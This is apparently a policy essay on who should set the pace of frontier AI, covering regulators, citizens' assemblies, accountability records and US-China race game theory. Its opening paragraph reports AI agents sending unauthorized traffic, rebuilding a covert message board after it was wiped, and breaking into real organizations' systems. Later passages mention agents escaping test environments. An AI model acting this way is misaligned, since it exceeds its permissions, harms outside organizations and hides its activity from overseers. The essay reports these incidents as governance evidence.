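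Officials may also not know enough. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies to them, and with AI, even the developer may not understand what its system is doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of evaluations restarting. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. An inspector reading company summaries in June would have missed all of this. Better access would help, and so would letting officials use the products. According to *Europe 2031*, a forecast essay that Landemore summarizes in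 *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, European regulators may not even use the tools they are supposed to regulate.

Rules can outlive the reasons for them, as the American ban on supersonic flight over land may have done. In AI, this could well happen to thresholds based on computing power. The EU's AI Act uses one to identify the models that need the most scrutiny, although the European Commission can change it. If better algorithms triple what developers get from the same computing power each year, after two years a company can train an equally capable model with a ninth as much, and a fixed threshold would miss it. As chips get cheaper, the same threshold would also begin to cover ordinary, harmless projects. An expiry date would force legislators to look at the rule again, but it would also let the rule's opponents end it by doing nothing.

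The worst failure would be a government that used its control of AI to control people. An administration able to hold back frontier models, as Trump's did in the summer of 2026, could give its friends early access to a model that finds flaws in everyone else's software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related danger, the surveillance trap, in which officials turn infrastructure built for protection into a means of control. A system that tracked every large cluster of chips to enforce a pause would also show officials what their critics were computing. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* criticizes an OpenAI report that uses the word "democratic" 13 times, and borrows Alexis de Tocqueville's fear of an "administrative despotism" whose subjects imagine that they obey only themselves. The alliance, which campaigns against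 regulation in general, is right that calling a power democratic does not limit it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists seven other traps. They include compliance theatre, where following a process replaces getting a result, and having so many regulators that nobody is accountable. Another is combining severe penalties with vague rules, which leads companies to avoid uses the regulator would have allowed. The book's general remedy is to specify the outcome, measure it, and keep the rule in proportion to the measured risk. This suits fraud or biased lending, where officials can count cases. To prevent a first AI catastrophe, regulators would have to measure warning signs instead, such as how often agents escape from test environments.

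### Bad regulators and bad markets

Markets fail too, so these failures do not show that markets would produce a better pace. The relevant comparison is between a real regulator and real companies. An invented example shows what the result depends on.

In a hypothetical group of 100 new models, five are dangerous. Each dangerous release costs the public $50 billion on average, and each delay of a safe model costs $5 billion. Without intervention, companies hold back one of the dangerous models.

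| Who decides | Dangerous models released | Safe models delayed | Public loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies alone | 4 | 0 | $200bn |
| A good regulator | 1 | 10 | $100bn |
| A captured regulator | 3 | 10 | $200bn |
| An overcautious regulator | 1 | 30 | $200bn |

The captured regulator does no worse than the companies, even though it stops only two of the five dangerous models. The overcautious one stops four but does no better, which is roughly the complaint about nuclear regulators. All three regulators would be far better than none if a dangerous release cost $500 billion instead, and worse than none if it cost $10 billion. How good a government has to be depends on how dangerous the models are, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether to trust officials with it.

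The example assumes that everyone eventually learns which models were dangerous. In practice, the public would hear about the regulator's and the companies' mistakes mostly from people with something to gain.

### A citizens' assembly for the frontier

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang propose giving part of the decision to ordinary people chosen by lot, rather than leaving it all to companies and officials. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) describes the races between companies and between countries as stag hunts, in which each side would slow down if it trusted the others to do so. That trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators hired by the companies, who judge by risk thresholds the companies set, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They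 want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier companies and national governments.

Democracy Without Borders, which also supports a global assembly, would select members at random for the same reason. Random selection makes an assembly hard to capture in advance, because lobbyists don't know who will be chosen. The European Union has used the method with people of several nationalities and languages. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites the EU's four panels of 200 citizens each as a precedent for a global assembly that would work alongside local ones.

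In her other 2026 essay, Landemore describes how such a process might run. Within months, AI companies would begin using their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Participants would then test and correct the resulting draft in online discussions. Finally, the United Nations would convene a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft, drawing on local and national assemblies and, where possible, referendums.

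Smaller exercises suggest that parts of this are possible. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with about 1,000 Americans to draw up principles for a model, and the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. In 2022 Meta held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Neither company asked people to decide anything that would have cost it much money. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, but Landemore, who advised the program, says the program never came close to what the company's reach could support.

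The assembly's conclusions would not be legally binding. Landemore compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners cite. The declaration took decades to gain its influence, which would be too slow for decisions about the next few years of AI. Landemore would also exclude countries that refuse to take part from joint safety research and from chip supplies on favorable terms, though it is unclear who could exclude the United States, whose companies dominate both.

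A Global Assembly discussed the climate crisis in 2021, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists among its lessons that institutions do not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure. An AI assembly would face stronger resistance. If it had 100 members in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Congress is unlikely to accept an American slowdown on the advice of a body with so few Americans. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to contradict their governments.

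A small assembly can misrepresent people by chance too. If exactly half of humanity favored a slowdown, a random group of 100 could easily contain anywhere from 40 to 60 supporters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests using AI to summarize many small discussions, so that tens of thousands of people could take part. But it would be strange to have AI companies' products summarize what people think of those companies, and the summaries may be biased. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

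Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would have the assembly decide what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and later review whether institutions acted accordingly. An assembly is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes specialists, secrecy and speed. In an emergency officials should act, but within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand. An assembly could usefully say, for instance, that it would accept a two-year delay in new medicines to halve a 5% risk of catastrophe. But it could not tell whether a company had secretly started a training run, so Landemore and Tang's witness would still depend on inspectors for its facts.

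The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to short-lived assemblies and too little to the lasting publics that shape collective behavior. After an assembly disbanded, a law that slowed AI would still need unions, parties, churches and newspapers to defend it for years against companies that wanted it repealed.

### Who can say no

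*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, begins with the people who already hold power over AI. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to change the outcome. It also requires that they be held accountable for failing to do so. An evaluator who can only publish a warning does not have control under this definition.

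The paper puts three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

1. Which person inside the organization has the power to stop a system, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organization do once AI systems produce their successors too quickly for people to review them?

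An adequate answer names a person, gives a date and a number that others can verify, and describes a power to stop that someone has used or tested. Otherwise, Rosenbacke and colleagues say, the power is only a claim. They would rather a company honestly say it has never stopped anything than describe its review process.

After November 2026, Anthropic could give a fairly good answer to the first question, because its chief executive had publicly delayed a training run for at least six weeks. Its answer to the second would be weaker. METR's staff can examine Anthropic's systems and publish what they find, but they cannot stop a training run. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can rely on serious government penalties, as Karpf notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

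For the third question, companies would publish how long they take to build a system and to check one. If a company built a new version every four weeks and checking took six, it would build 13 versions in a year, but its reviewers would finish checking only eight. The backlog of unchecked versions would grow every year unless the company hired more reviewers or built more slowly. These two numbers would give a legislature a much better basis for a speed limit than a general feeling that AI is moving too fast.

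For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish a record, because a company can do that alone without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. A contract could later give an outsider the power to stop a system, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. Starting with publication makes the proposal easy to adopt, but a company could truthfully publish that no outsider can stop it and carry on unchanged. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the name on the record is "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

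Naming a person could also add to the pressure on officials to be too strict. The paper compares an overly strict official to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. It proposes judging decisions by the evidence available at the time instead of by the result, and defending reasonable decisions that turn out badly. That would help only if reviewers examined refusals as closely as approvals.

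The same questions apply to governments. The Trump administration showed that the federal government could hold back models, but it published little about who had decided or on what grounds. A government could answer all three questions fully and still choose fast AI development, but voters would then know which official to hold responsible.

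## Whether restraint is justified if rivals do not join

Even a legislature with every right to slow AI can bind only the developers within its reach. If the United States held back and China did not, Chinese developers might build equally dangerous models only a little later, and American voters and inspectors would have no influence over them. The United States would also lose customers, military strength and much of its say over how the world uses AI. A company that stops while its competitors continue is in the same position. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, whose openly released models are catching up.

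People who make this objection can accept that it would be wise for everyone to slow down, but they deny that it is wise for anyone to go first.

### Two games with the same prizes

Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to slow down or race. Winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth 2, and sharing safe AI after a joint slowdown is worth 8. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 6 on average. The tables give the payoff to the country choosing the row. In this table, racing is perfectly safe.

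| Racing is safe | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 | 2 |
| Race | 10 | 6 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 6, although both would get 8 if they both slowed down. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is sure its rival will slow down gains even more by racing.

Now suppose any race has a 50% chance of ending with an AI that nobody controls, an outcome worth 0 to both countries. Every payoff that involves a race then falls by half.

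| Racing is dangerous | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 | 1 |
| Race | 5 | 3 |

This is now a stag hunt, in which each country wants to do whatever its rival does. If a country thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will slow down, racing is worth 3.6 on average and slowing 3.1, so it races. At 60%, slowing is worth 5.2 and racing 4.2, so it slows down. The break-even point is 40%, but it depends heavily on how dangerous the race is.

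| Chance that a race ends in loss of control | Confidence in the rival needed before slowing pays |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | No amount is enough |
| 25% | 86% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 5% |

### What the players would have to believe

Landemore and Tang think AI development is two stag hunts, with a race among companies inside a race between states. In a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if none leaves to chase a hare. Landemore and Tang link the two races through the claim that China will win if America slows down, which they call the main argument of American labs and officials against binding regulation. If the race between states ended, the companies would lose their best excuse for opposing such regulation.

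Either race would instead be a prisoner's dilemma only if the players believed that winning alone, despite its risks, was better than a shared slowdown. In the example, they would have to put the chance of losing control below 20%. That limit rises to 36% if a joint slowdown would also carry a 20% chance of disaster. It falls to about 7% if the players consider losing control much worse than losing the race and give it a payoff of −20 instead of 0. Two governments that both estimate the risk at 10% could therefore be playing different games if one considers extinction much worse than the other does.

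President Trump's remark, quoted by Hendrix, that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he expects the winner to keep the gains. If so, he is in a prisoner's dilemma, and better inspection of China would not persuade him to slow down. Landemore and Tang describe how the race looks to someone who fears AI enough, but which game a country is playing depends on what its leaders believe. For both sides to hold back, each also has to know what the other believes. An American president who feared losing control of AI, but thought China's leaders did not, would expect them to race and would race too.

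If the race with China ended, the companies would lose an excuse, but they would still have their main incentive, which is competition for customers. But the race among American developers is easier to stop than the race with China, because one law could bind them all. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require them to pace their work, with almost no preparation on its part. A commenter on its blog replied that no existing law allows this.

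### A race that the AI might win

Grace argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that AI development is unlike an ordinary arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. In an ordinary arms race, a country can become safer by pulling ahead, since its missiles do not acquire goals of their own. But a country that is first to build an uncontrollable AI loses along with everyone else.

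She argues that whether racing makes sense then depends on how much safety a slower pace brings, how much one side's safety work protects everyone, how bad it is to fall behind, how much danger each extra racer adds, and how the others react. She concludes that going slowly could be the best choice even for one country acting alone.

Slowing alone is justified only under fairly extreme assumptions. In the dangerous version of the example, it is the better choice only if a second racer would raise the chance of losing control from 50% to more than 83%. If losing to the rival were half as good as winning, that threshold would fall to 67%. So Grace's argument is a strong reason to think the race is a stag hunt, but a much weaker reason to slow down while a rival races. The lower threshold also shows why hostility is dangerous, since a country that can tolerate its rival's victory has less reason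 to race.

### Keeping a democracy in the lead

Some people find that victory unacceptable because the country that leads in AI may gain great power over the others. An elected government with courts, a free press and an opposition is less likely to abuse that power, and its citizens can replace it if it does. A government without those limits could use AI to watch its whole population and stay in office indefinitely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised a more immediate concern, calling America's lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

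This is a good reason not to fall behind, but a country can give up part of a lead without losing all of it. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead. If it cut its pace by 10% and China did not slow down, China would need seven and a half years to catch up, or 18 months if the cut were 50%. The case for a democratic lead therefore counts against a long halt much more than against a modest slowdown. Bessent himself thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. If he is right, a modest slowdown is less risky, especially while export controls remain. These figures hold only if the pace is steady, though, and a small lead could become decisive if AI took over most AI research.

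The software engineer Robert O'Callahan (2026) asks what winning the AI race would mean and where its finish line is. Anyone who wants to win first and slow down afterwards needs an answer, because without a finish line the time to slow down never comes. A democracy's lead also protects nobody if its developers lose control of the model that put them ahead.

### Where the United States and China stand

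In 2022, Grace collected objections to slowing AI, including that "some countries are large, scary, and hard to talk to". The American and Chinese governments talked about AI in 2026 but made no commitment on its pace.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials held a first formal dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight outcomes. The governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

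Two days before the presidents met again, nobody had said publicly who would staff that channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

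Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's official account had one line on AI, about keeping it "always under human control". Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in major military decisions. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) calls this "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

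Thorbecke is more encouraged by China's companies. One analysis of 857 model releases up to mid-September found that only 3.6% came with a published safety report. Since then, Tencent has issued an 81-page report that includes outside evaluations, and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside test of whether one of its models could escape human control. The Chinese government's latest AI safety framework names loss of control as a risk. A country could do all this and still race, but it is evidence that some Chinese developers and officials fear the same disaster as their American counterparts, and a stag hunt requires that fear on both sides. Thorbecke adds that a ruling party so attached to control has little reason to let AI escape it.

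### What inspectors could check

Each government would also want proof that the other had slowed down. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that this could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could count the missiles and watch the other side destroy them. Inspectors could not count AI capabilities that way, so they would have to check what developers need to produce them.

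| What to check | What makes it possible | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Few factories can make them, so officials could record and track each one | Smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began |
| Large data centers | They draw enormous amounts of power and show up in satellite images | What the chips inside are computing |
| Large training runs | They occupy many thousands of chips for weeks and leave records that inspectors could sample | Runs split among several sites, or smaller runs that use better algorithms |

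Research into better algorithms would be the hardest part to check, because it needs fewer chips and leaves little physical trace.

O'Callahan suggests that Americans can trust China's leading companies more easily than the Chinese can trust America's, because China's companies publish their models' weights and everyone would notice if they stopped. But Thorbecke reports that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, so this practice has already begun to change. Outsiders also can't learn about a model still in training from published weights.

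Inspectors would need to detect a violation before the cheating country gained a decisive lead. Suppose that a secret project needs six months to gain that lead. Inspectors with a 30% chance of detecting it each month would catch it in time in 88% of cases, and those with a 10% chance would do so in 47%. If AI sped up its own development so much that the project needed only three months, inspectors with a 30% monthly chance would catch it in time in only 66% of cases. Verification is therefore easier to set up before AI research is automated than after.

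### Slowing alone, slowing together and seeking an agreement

A company or country might have a duty to slow down alone, to slow down if its rivals do, or to work for an agreement that they all slow down. The objection that rivals might not join is mainly a reason to doubt the duty to slow down alone.

How much one developer achieves by stopping depends on where the danger comes from. If five companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a disaster and one of them stops, the total yearly risk falls by about a fifth, from 4.9% to 3.9%, even if no rival cooperates. But if the danger comes from whoever first builds a particular system, the company that stops may only change who builds it. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

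Even then, developers still have some duties to hold back alone. The owner of a factory that poisons a river cannot excuse it by saying that another factory would have done the same. Likewise, a developer that expects its model to hack into hospitals should not release it, whatever its competitors are doing. A developer with a comfortable lead can also take precautions that would leave one in second place too far behind.

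The objection that rivals won't slow down doesn't count against a duty to slow down if they do, because that duty requires no sacrifice while they are racing. If an official says that America can't slow down because China won't, that reason would no longer apply if China agreed to slow down. An official who would still refuse has some other reason for opposing a slowdown.

Conditional promises are easy to make, though, so a rival has little reason to believe one. A government could make its promise more credible by stating which limit it would accept and what proof it would want, and by letting inspectors into its own data centers first. These steps could be enough to change what the rival does in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement would also need penalties for cheating, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

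The duty to work for an agreement gets stronger if the objection is right, because an agreement is worth most when slowing down alone is dangerous. In the dangerous version of the example, a joint slowdown would give each country 5 points more than a race. If trying to negotiate one lost a country 0.1 points, the attempt would be worthwhile with any chance of success above 2%. Some of this work has started without governments. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts discuss shared dangers.

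Negotiating also has risks. A rival might use the talks to catch up, or a president eager for a deal might accept weak inspections. A government can guard against both by continuing development until it has an agreement it can verify. Someone who thinks Trump was right not to slow American AI development alone can therefore also think he should discuss the pace of AI development with Xi in Miami.
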